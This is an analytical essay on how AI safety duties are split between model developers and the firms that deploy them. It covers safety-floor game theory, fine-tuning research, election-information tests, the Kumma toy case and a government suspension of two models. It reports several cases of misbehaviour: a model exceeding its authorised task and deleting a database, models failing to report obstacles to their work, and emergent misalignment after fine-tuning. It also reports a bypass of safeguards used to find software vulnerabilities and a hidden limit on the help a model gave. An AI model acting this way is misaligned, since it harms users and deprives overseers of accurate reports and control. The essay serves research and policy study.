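A more detailed contract could work, under which the developer gets nothing unless the model reaches 0.5 and the deployer gets nothing unless the product reaches 1. Laufer and colleagues describe the floors as a kind of contract, and if a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce them, a court could perhaps enforce the same terms between the firms. This weakens the argument for regulation based on the firms' gain. A better argument is the need to protect patients, who aren't party to the contract.

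### How general the two results are

Laufer and colleagues prove two theorems about the safety-only game, which hold for any positive revenue and costs of the form used here, as long as each firm gets some of the revenue. First, there is always some floor on the deployer, below the product's unregulated safety, that backfires. Second, floors slightly above both firms' unregulated levels always raise safety and both payoffs. In the example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each payoff from 0.1875 to 0.1924. The firms gain most with floors of 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 and 1.5 they earn the same as without regulation, and beyond 1 and 2 they drop out.

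In the 2026 paper, each firm also invests in the product's performance, such as how well it summarises notes. Backfiring still occurs as long as neither safety work nor performance work raises the cost of the other too much. If one does, the firms may invest nothing in safety without regulation, and a floor can't lower a level that is already zero. For both firms to gain, the two kinds of work must also not lower each other's cost too much. If they do, the firms may already have a market incentive to do plenty of both.

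(The 2026 paper prints the backfiring floor as just below the *developer's* unregulated safety. Its own example fits only the product's, since a floor of 0.24 on the deployer would change nothing above.)

The theorems prove that some floors backfire, but not that regulators are likely to choose one. Laufer and colleagues also solved the game on a computer for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits, using three rules for how the firms bargain. Some floors backfired under each rule, but only in a "narrow set of parameter values with modest safety impacts". Floors that benefited both firms covered a wider range.

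### What the results depend on

The game assumes that safety earns revenue. If customers paid nothing for it, the firms would provide none without regulation. A floor then could neither backfire nor make the firms better off, but it could still make the product safer, as long as the firms earned enough from performance to stay in business. The less customers pay for safety, the smaller the problem. With an equal split and *r* at 0.2 instead of 1, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of only 0.1, and the only floors that backfire are those between 0.075 and 0.1, which are lower than almost any serious rule would set.

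The warning about backfiring therefore applies much more to faults that customers notice and care about, such as wrong drug names, than to a model's ability to help an attacker. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone break into a power company.

The game also assumes that **the deployer's effort can replace the developer's**, which is more plausible for some hazards than others. If a product is instead only as safe as the weaker of its two layers, the model and the application, the developer can't rely on the deployer to make up for a worse model, because the deployer would miss its floor and drop out. The floor then no longer backfires, but it also can't benefit both firms, because the firm that wants less safety already gets the level it wants, and a stricter floor would cost it money.

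Laufer and colleagues also assume that the deployer cannot make the product less safe than the AI model it receives. In a footnote to a June 2025 version of their paper, they acknowledge that fine-tuning for performance can degrade safety. If a deployer can undo some of the developer's safety work, a safety floor on the developer alone no longer guarantees a safer product.

The payoffs leave out harm to outsiders. Such harm doesn't affect how the firms behave, so both theorems still hold, but it changes which floors are best. Suppose each unit of safety also saves patients a loss of 1. With this benefit included, the best level of product safety is 2, twice the level at which the firms earn most. At 2, both firms would just break even. A rule that both firms welcome may therefore be much too weak, and their support for it is poor evidence that it protects patients. Making the firms share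 liability for patients' losses would help, but they would still undercount the benefit. With equal shares, each firm would put in 0.5, and product safety would reach only 1.

The last big assumption is that the regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall. If it can't, the floors have no effect, and both results disappear. Suppose instead that the regulator can't measure the product's safety but can check the deployer's effort, and requires 0.3. The developer gains nothing by cutting back, because the deployer no longer has to fill the gap, so it still puts in 0.25 and product safety rises to 0.55. In this game, a duty to take particular steps, such as testing or human review, doesn't backfire the way a duty to reach a particular result can.

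That conclusion depends on the two firms' efforts simply adding up. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the deployer to a restaurant that must inspect every ingredient while its suppliers have no duties. The restaurant's inspection overlaps with the supplier's work because it catches some of what the supplier missed. If the restaurant catches nine bad ingredients in ten, a supplier that removes a hundred of them spares diners only ten. The supplier then has less reason to remove them, even though the restaurant has done no more than the rule requires. Deployer steps that duplicate the developer's work are therefore more likely to weaken the developer's effort than steps only the deployer can take, such as testing the product on a hospital's own notes.

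### More customers and more developers

The formal results cover one developer and one deployer, although real developers have thousands of customers. Suppose the example has ten deployers, each a tenth of the size, and the regulator sets a floor only for the one that makes medical software. The developer would lose revenue from the other nine if it stopped work, so it cuts its effort only from 0.25 to 0.225. The floor is then unlikely to backfire in the medical product, since it can do so only if it is set between 0.4875 and 0.5.

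However, the safety of the other nine products falls from 0.5 to 0.475 because they are built on the same, slightly less safe model. The same drop occurs with a strong floor of 0.8, even though the medical product becomes much safer. A regulator that looked only at medical products would count the rule as a success. The drop is small when the regulated sector brings in a small part of the developer's revenue, and it grows as more sectors get their own rules.

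Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition between developers could plausibly reduce backfiring, because a deployer could earn more by switching to a safer model. With the 0.49 floor, the deployer earns only 0.0049 when its developer does nothing. It would earn about 0.187 with a rival developer that offered the same terms and a model with safety of 0.25. Competition would help less if deployers couldn't tell which model was safer, or if switching meant repeating months of tests.

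### What data would test the theory

Nobody has yet observed backfiring in AI regulation. Laufer and colleagues say there were few observable examples of how AI safety rules work in practice, so they offer comparisons from other industries. In one, American courts in the 1990s held the early internet service Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while its competitor CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. This gave services a reason not to moderate, but the rulings penalized a service for its own effort, which isn't quite the same as placing a duty on another firm.

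Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer parallel. Investigations linked fatal crashes to contractors working under strict financial and management policies that Amazon had set. Amazon denied liability, arguing that the contractors were responsible. The case illustrates how a powerful firm can leave safety duties with a weaker one, but it doesn't establish that Amazon would have spent more on safety if the contractors had had no duties.

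A direct test would compare what developers spend on safety for each kind of use before and after a rule that binds only deployers in one sector. If a country introduced strict testing duties for deployers of medical software but not legal software, researchers could compare the developer's spending on clinical safety with its spending on legal safety. They would also need the deployers' spending, to see who filled any gap, and the firms' revenue-sharing terms, since the theory predicts more backfiring where the developer takes a larger share. The test would be harder to run in the EU, where developers and deployers both have duties, because a developer there might be responding to its own duties.

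Spending is an imperfect measure, because a developer that finds a cheaper way to prevent errors may spend less and still produce a safer model. Researchers could also give each new model the same set of clinical and legal notes, without any deployer's prompts or filters, and count the errors. Models improve quickly, so clinical errors would probably fall regardless of the rule's effect. If they fell more slowly than legal errors after the rule came in, that would be a sign that the developer was easing off. Outsiders could run this comparison now on any model they can access through an interface, but only the firms can supply the spending figures and contract terms.

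## Whether safety can be divided between the model and the application

The first disagreement about developers and deployers is over the technical question of whether good work on one layer of a product can make up for poor work on the other. The game with safety floors added the two firms' efforts together, which assumes that it can. In a real product, this depends on how the layers fail.

Suppose the model fails with probability *p*, the application fails with probability *q*, and the failures are independent. Some faults reach the patient only if both layers fail. The dropped "null" is an example, because either firm could prevent it. The chance of harm is then *pq*, and the firm that can prevent the fault more cheaply should do most of the prevention. Other tasks need both layers to succeed. To write a discharge letter, the application has to fetch the right patient's notes and the model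 has to summarise them correctly. If either fails, the letter is wrong, so the chance of harm is *p* + *q* − *pq*.

| | Harm if either layer can stop the fault | Harm if both layers must work |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer fails 10% of the time | 1% | 19% |
| The developer halves the model's failures | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| The software firm makes the application perfect | 0% | 10% |

A perfect application makes the developer's work on dropped words unnecessary, but it can't bring the share of wrong letters below 10%, because the model still has to write the letters.

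These calculations use a fixed failure rate for the model. But a deployer can raise that rate by altering the model, and researchers have been measuring the size of the increase since 2023.

### What fine-tuning does to the developer's safety work

A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, but a customer's fine-tuning can weaken that training. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using models from Meta and OpenAI that are now long out of date. Harmful examples weakened the safety training most, but ordinary, widely used datasets also weakened it somewhat. A medical software firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand good summaries could therefore make it less safe without intending to. The developer's test results describe the model it released, which may differ from the one the customer runs.

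In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had registered in advance. The second figure is probably the better guide, since hand-picked questions can exaggerate an effect. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, so the model had apparently learned something about the purpose of the code.

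Later experiments have produced larger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of its answers that were misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then tried to repair the model by steering, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level, but left 24.2% and 20.8% of answers misaligned. A firm that tested only for honesty would have missed the remaining misalignment.

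Prevention has worked better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, up to 45.4% of answers became misaligned, which is good evidence that the pattern causes the problem. But blocking it requires control of the training run and access to the model's internals. On a fine-tuning service, only the developer or the cloud host has both, even though the software firm chose to fine-tune and supplied the data. With open weights, the software firm would have to block the pattern itself.

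A developer may also be able to predict some of the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules for one of these fine-tunings, and none left the model clearly better aligned without making it learn the task less well. So a careful deployer probably can't avoid the problem just by changing its training settings.

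Some of these results may be fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training could quickly restore a model, but most of that apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. The overall rate of misalignment is also a poor basis for approving a fine-tuned model, because two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found this by applying one procedure to eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, testing for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and using matched harmless data as a control.

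Most of this research uses data that the researchers chose because it was bad. A firm that trains on good clinical summaries shouldn't expect 40% of its model's answers to go wrong. Its data might still have flaws that nobody has noticed, such as notes recording examinations that never took place. The firm's own tests could easily miss the resulting misbehaviour, because they would cover summaries and the misbehaviour would appear elsewhere. The risk also depends on the application, since a misaligned model has many more chances to recommend a crime in a chat service for patients than in a product that accepts only clinical notes.

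### Rules for firms that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what policymakers should do about firms that modify other firms' models. Its definition of modification includes fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools and building programs around it, so it would cover most application builders.

Firms that modify a model can increase risk by weakening its safeguards or making it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements made after training. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On those figures, if a developer spent $100 million on a model and released it after finding it just short of a dangerous ability,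 a customer could add that ability for under $1 million. Williams and colleagues admit that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", though they think this may be partly because harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

One option is to regulate the modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But there are thousands of modifiers, many are small, and a firm that rents a model may not have enough access to find out what it has broken. Rules could instead require developers to limit what customers may change, watch for forbidden fine-tuning, or leave a safety margin for likely modifications. Developers are better resourced, and several already do some of this. They can't foresee every modification, though, and most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public.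 Developers might also respond by banning useful changes. (OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning limits its customers in the same way, whatever its motive.)

The remaining option is to add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. This would be cheap and flexible, but regulators could not stop a dangerous modification before it hurt someone.

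Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately. When governments regulate developers, they would also require them to identify modifications that could make the risk unacceptable and to add safeguards where feasible. Rules for modifiers would follow only if harm continued, and would apply only to firms that had modified an already regulated model. Such a firm would be covered if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had some other reason to think the modified model might be unacceptably risky. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks, or heavy use of computing power. A covered firm would have to register and show either that it had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

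This is a reasonable way to spare the medical software firm a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't deal well with the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found. A firm that doesn't know that fine-tuning on its summaries has weakened the model's refusals hasn't knowingly altered a safeguard, and may have no other reason to worry. It therefore relies largely on the developer's warning, which would be more useful if it came with a test that the firm could run before and after fine-tuning.

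### Repairs in the application and in the model

A deployer can also make a product safer without changing the model. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, failed more often than their predecessors in two tests to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and these substantially reduced the omissions with the same models.

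The repair protects people who use Codex, but a company that builds its own coding tool on the same model has to learn that the problem exists and then write its own instructions. OpenAI had an advantage because it made both the model and the application and had run the tests that exposed the fault.

OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault in the model itself. After the Hugging Face breach, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised task when the task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its released products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. It also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks. These gains reach every customer that adopts the model, including those that write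 poor instructions. Astra still drew some flags, however, and one bad decision was enough to delete the PocketOS database when an access token allowed deletion.

### Safeguards that a deployer may not inherit

Some of a developer's safeguards belong to its own application, so a firm that rents the model doesn't automatically get them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes safeguards in both the model and the application. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly, and that training applies in any product built on the model. On Claude.ai, its own chat service, Anthropic adds a system prompt about neutrality and a banner that sends voters to a non-partisan source for registration rules and polling places. Web search supplies recent facts when it is enabled. A company building a voting assistant through the developer interface would have to provide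 its own banner and instructions.

Whether safety can be divided between the model and the application came into dispute in autumn 2026. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a test of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

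Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web. If so, the missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors. Anthropic's explanation would still worry anyone who had built a voting assistant through that interface, since their users would also have lacked the safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had made a similar defence earlier, dismissing a voting test run through a developer interface as unlike its chatbot and pointing developers to a guide.

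The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot may be evidence that the application matters, because Microsoft has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models. But the two services may have been running different versions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Giving a chatbot extra sources of information doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships that supply trusted election information, yet ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

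A developer can also leave its own safeguards off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months, Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biological content, did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its models. Any refusal training those models had would still have applied. But anyone who counted on both layers to protect those exchanges would have been wrong, and a deployer would have been even less likely than Anthropic to notice.

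### High scores and wrong answers

The voting results also illustrate that a developer's general tests may reveal little about how well a model does a particular job. In April 2026 Anthropic gave two Claude models 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In a separate test, they searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Six months later, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the non-profit's voting questions.

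Both sets of results can be right. Anthropic measured whether Claude refused to write misinformation and whether it looked things up, and a model can do both and still repeat an old deadline from a web page. The October test may also have used newer models. The "100%" from April was not meant to measure accuracy, and a deployer that read it that way would have made a serious mistake.

Averages can also hide that some users get a much worse product. Gardner reports that in the non-profit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would want separate results for Spanish before it relied on a general score.

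An error in an answer does not necessarily harm anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched political issues with AI models or with Google Search and learned about as much either way. The experiment used older models and covered topics such as immigration and climate policy, where a single wrong date matters less than it does on polling day. Still, it suggests that a field test should compare a product with what people would otherwise use. For a medical scribe, the comparison would be with the notes doctors write without it, which also contain mistakes.

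### Material that only the developer can leave out

A deployer cannot control what a model learned before the deployer received it. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but that its predecessor had scored only 33%.

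So the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The rest probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot is unlikely to want to remove because customers pay for it. This is a modest safeguard, and somebody with enough data and computing power could presumably teach the model the missing material again. But they would have to supply that material, which is usually much harder than stripping out refusal training to recover an ability the model already has.

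Moonshot also had to act before it published the weights, because no deployer's filter can affect an attacker who has downloaded a separate copy.

### Testing the layers separately and together

Most tests so far have changed either one layer or everything at once. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models could run a political influence campaign on their own. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. The difference is large, but the test doesn't show how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the system around it.

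A better experiment would run the same requests through four versions of a product: one with no safeguards, one with safeguards only in the model, one with safeguards only in the application, and one with both. Suppose the unprotected product causes harm in 100 of 1,000 trials, and each safeguard stops 80% of the failures in its own layer. The results could then look like this:

| Safeguards in place | Harm if the layers miss different faults | Harm if they miss the same faults | Harm if both layers must work |
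|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model only | 20 | 20 | 61 |
| Application only | 20 | 20 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 20 | 20 |

The relevant comparison is between how much a safeguard achieves alone and how much it adds when the other is already in place. If the layers miss the same faults, the second safeguard adds nothing, and the firm that can provide one more cheaply might as well take full responsibility. If they miss different faults, the second safeguard prevents another 16 cases, which may or may not justify its cost. If both layers must work, the second prevents 41 cases after the first prevented 39, so excusing either firm would be a bad mistake.

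With 1,000 trials for each version, a difference between 4 faults and 20 would be about three times what chance would normally produce. Measuring a fault that occurs once in 10,000 notes would require a far larger experiment. Researchers should also count how many legitimate requests each version refuses, because a product that refused to summarise anything would get a perfect safety score.

They should then repeat all four versions after fine-tuning the model on a deployer's ordinary data, with a second copy fine-tuned on unrelated harmless data as a control. If the model's safeguard stopped 80% of failures before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, a division of labour based on the original test would be out of date as soon as the deployer finished training. The experiment would need separate runs for dropped words, overdose questions and help with cyberattacks, because the layers may substitute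 for each other in some cases but not others.

Outsiders could do all this with open weights, provided they kept the unprotected versions contained. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply a version without its safeguards. For the medical product, outsiders would also need the software firm's prompts and filters, as well as a hospital's notes.

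## What each party knows, and who has the final say in practice

No single firm has everything needed to run the experiment with four versions of a product. Firms face a milder form of this problem every day, because each makes safety decisions with only part of the relevant information. The firm with the formal right to decide may not know enough to use that right.

### What the documentation tells a deployer

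The medical software firm starts with what the developer has published. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose to the public. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the questions were new. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Some of the questions, such as how much water training used, have no bearing on a discharge letter. These matter more to the firm:

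| Information | Developers that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| How the developer numbers and retires versions | 7 at most |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
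| Code and prompts for rerunning the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between test questions and training data | 0 |

Nearly every developer publishes capability scores, but very few publish what a customer would need to check them. A score can be much too high if the test questions overlap with the training data. Suppose a model answers 90% of a medical test correctly, but half the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. That means it got only 80% of the unfamiliar questions right, so on new cases it makes twice as many mistakes as the 90% score suggests.

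The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more evidence because they take on some of the model's risks. However, one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39. The Index counts only public disclosures, and a large bank can probably get more information under a confidentiality agreement than a small software firm can. The models it covers date from May 2025 or earlier, so individual scores may be out of date.

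Even complete documentation describes a model only in the settings the developer has tried. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. The first attempt lost money. A second, with better models and another AI agent as chief executive, went much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Anthropic's results from its own offices would have been a poor guide for the newspaper.

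### What a developer can learn from its logs

If the software firm rents the model through the developer's interface, every note and every summary passes through the developer's servers. The developer could in principle notice that "null" appeared in a note but not in its summary. But it would have to be looking for that, and the log wouldn't show whether the doctor put the word back or what anyone told the patient. Misuse is sometimes easier to detect, because a request for attack code is itself evidence. The model has no more information than the log contains. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards around it.

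Developers that sell to businesses can know little about how customers use their models. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and Writer, which both scored well overall, disclose that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. The Index gives credit for admitting such a gap and naming the party that could fill it, so Writer's score of 100% on usage data doesn't mean that Writer has the data. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, but these reveal little about products that other firms have built.

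Privacy terms can limit what a developer learns even from traffic on its own servers. With the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the change "carries real costs for us with customers", but says it helps the company investigate jailbreaks. For example, an attacker might spread a job over twenty harmless-looking requests in two weeks, and nobody could connect them if the developer deleted each one immediately.

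A hospital has good reasons to resist such terms, since the data are its patients' records. One compromise for ordinary faults is for the software firm to keep the logs and send the developer only the few notes that went wrong, with the names removed. This may work better than a 30-day rule, because a patient may take months to discover a wrong diagnosis. It doesn't help with misuse, because attackers won't report what they did.

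Cloud hosting can also prevent the developer from seeing traffic, although the host might be able to spot someone trying the same attack on several developers' models, which no single developer could do. When customers run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer learns of a fault only if somebody reports it.

### Tests that go out of date

Suppose the software firm has checked 3,000 notes and found no serious errors, and the developer then replaces the model. The firm can no longer rely on that check, because the new version may fail on notes that the old one handled well.

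The firm can run the same 3,000 notes through the new model and ask a clinician to check only the summaries in which a drug, a number or a negative finding differs from the old summary. If 5% of the summaries differ in this way, the work takes 12.5 hours, compared with 250 hours to check them all again. The result is about as reassuring as a full check if the comparison software catches every difference that matters. But the firm needs access to both models at once, or at least a saved copy of the old summaries, and enough time to fix any problems it finds.

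The developer decides how much time customers have for this comparison. OpenAI advises customers to make it and also sets the deadline for finishing it. When OpenAI retires a model, customers can no longer use any fine-tuned versions of it. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models. This matters less for the open models from DeepSeek and Meta, since customers can keep the old weights.

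A product can also change while the model keeps its name. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and when Anthropic restored it on 1 July 2026, the model had a stricter classifier to screen requests for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warns that this classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

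If 1% of requests are blocked and answered by Opus 4.8 instead, and a coding agent makes 50 requests per task, then about 40% of tasks will include at least one answer from a model that the deployer may never have tested in its product. This assumes that the blocks are independent. In practice they probably cluster in security-related work, so they would affect fewer tasks but disrupt each affected task more.

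Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 was even harder to test for. According to Willison (2026), the model's system card said that Fable would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, and Opus 4.8 now answers those requests too. When a limit is hidden, a deployer can't tell whether weak results come from the limit or from the model's lack of ability, so it can't plan around the limit as it could if the limit were visible.

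### Whose instructions come first

The developer has formal authority over its customers through its usage policies and through training its model to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the application builder (which OpenAI, confusingly, calls the "developer"), and then those of the user. OpenAI keeps the fixed rules relatively few and makes the rest defaults that builders and users can change.

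| Kind of instruction | What can override it | In the medical-notes product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard rules | Nothing from the software firm or the doctor | No help with making a bomb, whatever the prompt |
| The software firm's instructions | OpenAI's hard rules | "Never suggest a diagnosis" holds even if a doctor asks for one |
| Defaults on truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction from the firm or the doctor | The model shouldn't drift into a slanted account without being told to |
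| Defaults on tone and style | Even an implied preference | A formal prompt gets a formal letter |

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses a similar order: Anthropic, then the firm that builds the product (the "operator"), then the user. It applies the order less strictly and doesn't let an operator turn Claude against users' basic interests. Under either document, the software firm can use a sentence in the system prompt to narrow what its product does, but not to remove the developer's firmest limits.

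These rankings describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI tries to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models. It admits that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and never covers every case. When the software firm writes "never suggest a diagnosis", it therefore relies on OpenAI's training to make the model obey. OpenAI has released tests that compare its models with the Spec, but the firm still has to test its own instruction on its own notes.

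Tool permissions give deployers firmer control, because a model can't use a tool it can't reach. If the firm wants to be sure its scribe never orders a blood test, it should leave out the connection to the ordering system. An instruction not to order tests is weaker, because the model may not follow it.

### The bear that outsiders tested

In November 2025, a case involving a talking teddy bear called Kumma tested how much a usage policy achieves when the developer doesn't know what its customer is selling. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold the bear. On 13 November the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a report on AI toys that called Kumma "particularly sexually explicit", according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The bear had explained sexual fetishes to PIRG's testers and told them where to find knives.

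OpenAI acted quickly after the findings were published. On 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy (CNN, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, 2025). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that the company then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit.

It is less clear what either firm knew before PIRG's report. OpenAI's policies already prohibited any use that would "exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", and its servers presumably handled the bear's conversations. But The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reports that OpenAI disclosed the suspension when asked about PIRG's findings. In the statements reporters quoted, OpenAI didn't claim to have found the problem itself. FoloToy could have tested the bear with the same conversations before selling it,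 and either it didn't or it sold the bear despite what it found.

OpenAI's suspension also couldn't fix everything PIRG had found, because Kumma's owners could choose among several models. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while advice on finding knives, pills and matches came from a Mistral model. FoloToy was the only firm that could correct both problems.

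The bear was soon back on sale. FoloToy said it had completed "a full week of rigorous review", and Landymore found two of OpenAI's newer models among the options on the toy's web portal. AFP, however, found that FoloToy credited a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, on its website. Both reports could be accurate, since the toy offered a choice of models. Landymore asked OpenAI and FoloToy whether OpenAI had restored access, but neither answered. If FoloToy did move to Coze, it avoided OpenAI's authority by changing supplier, which any customer can do if a rival model is good enough.

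PIRG later tested how carefully developers check new customers. It signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", and Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on each of three developers' platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time. Google's terms prohibit using its Gemini interface in products for under-18s, but toys on the market use it, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

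A question at sign-up is weak protection, because a customer can lie. It is harder to deceive a developer that tries out the product. Spending 15 minutes talking to each of 10,000 products would take 2,500 hours, which is not much more than one employee's working year. Customers can change their products the next day, so the developer would have to repeat the trials. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal approves almost everything because checking takes too much work, but checking talking toys takes little work, even with repeated trials.

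### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 the US government overruled both the developer and the deployers of an AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled them for everyone that night.

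Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including a competitor's open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had planned to end access, and no promise Anthropic had made to them could have overridden the order.

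Some customers had information that might have kept part of the service running. A hospital, for example, might have been able to confirm which of its staff were US citizens, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Because the order took effect at once, there was no time to collect this information or agree on how far to trust it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality.

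The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can have less than nine hours of downtime a year, so a product that ran only on Fable 5 would have used up about 52 years' allowance.

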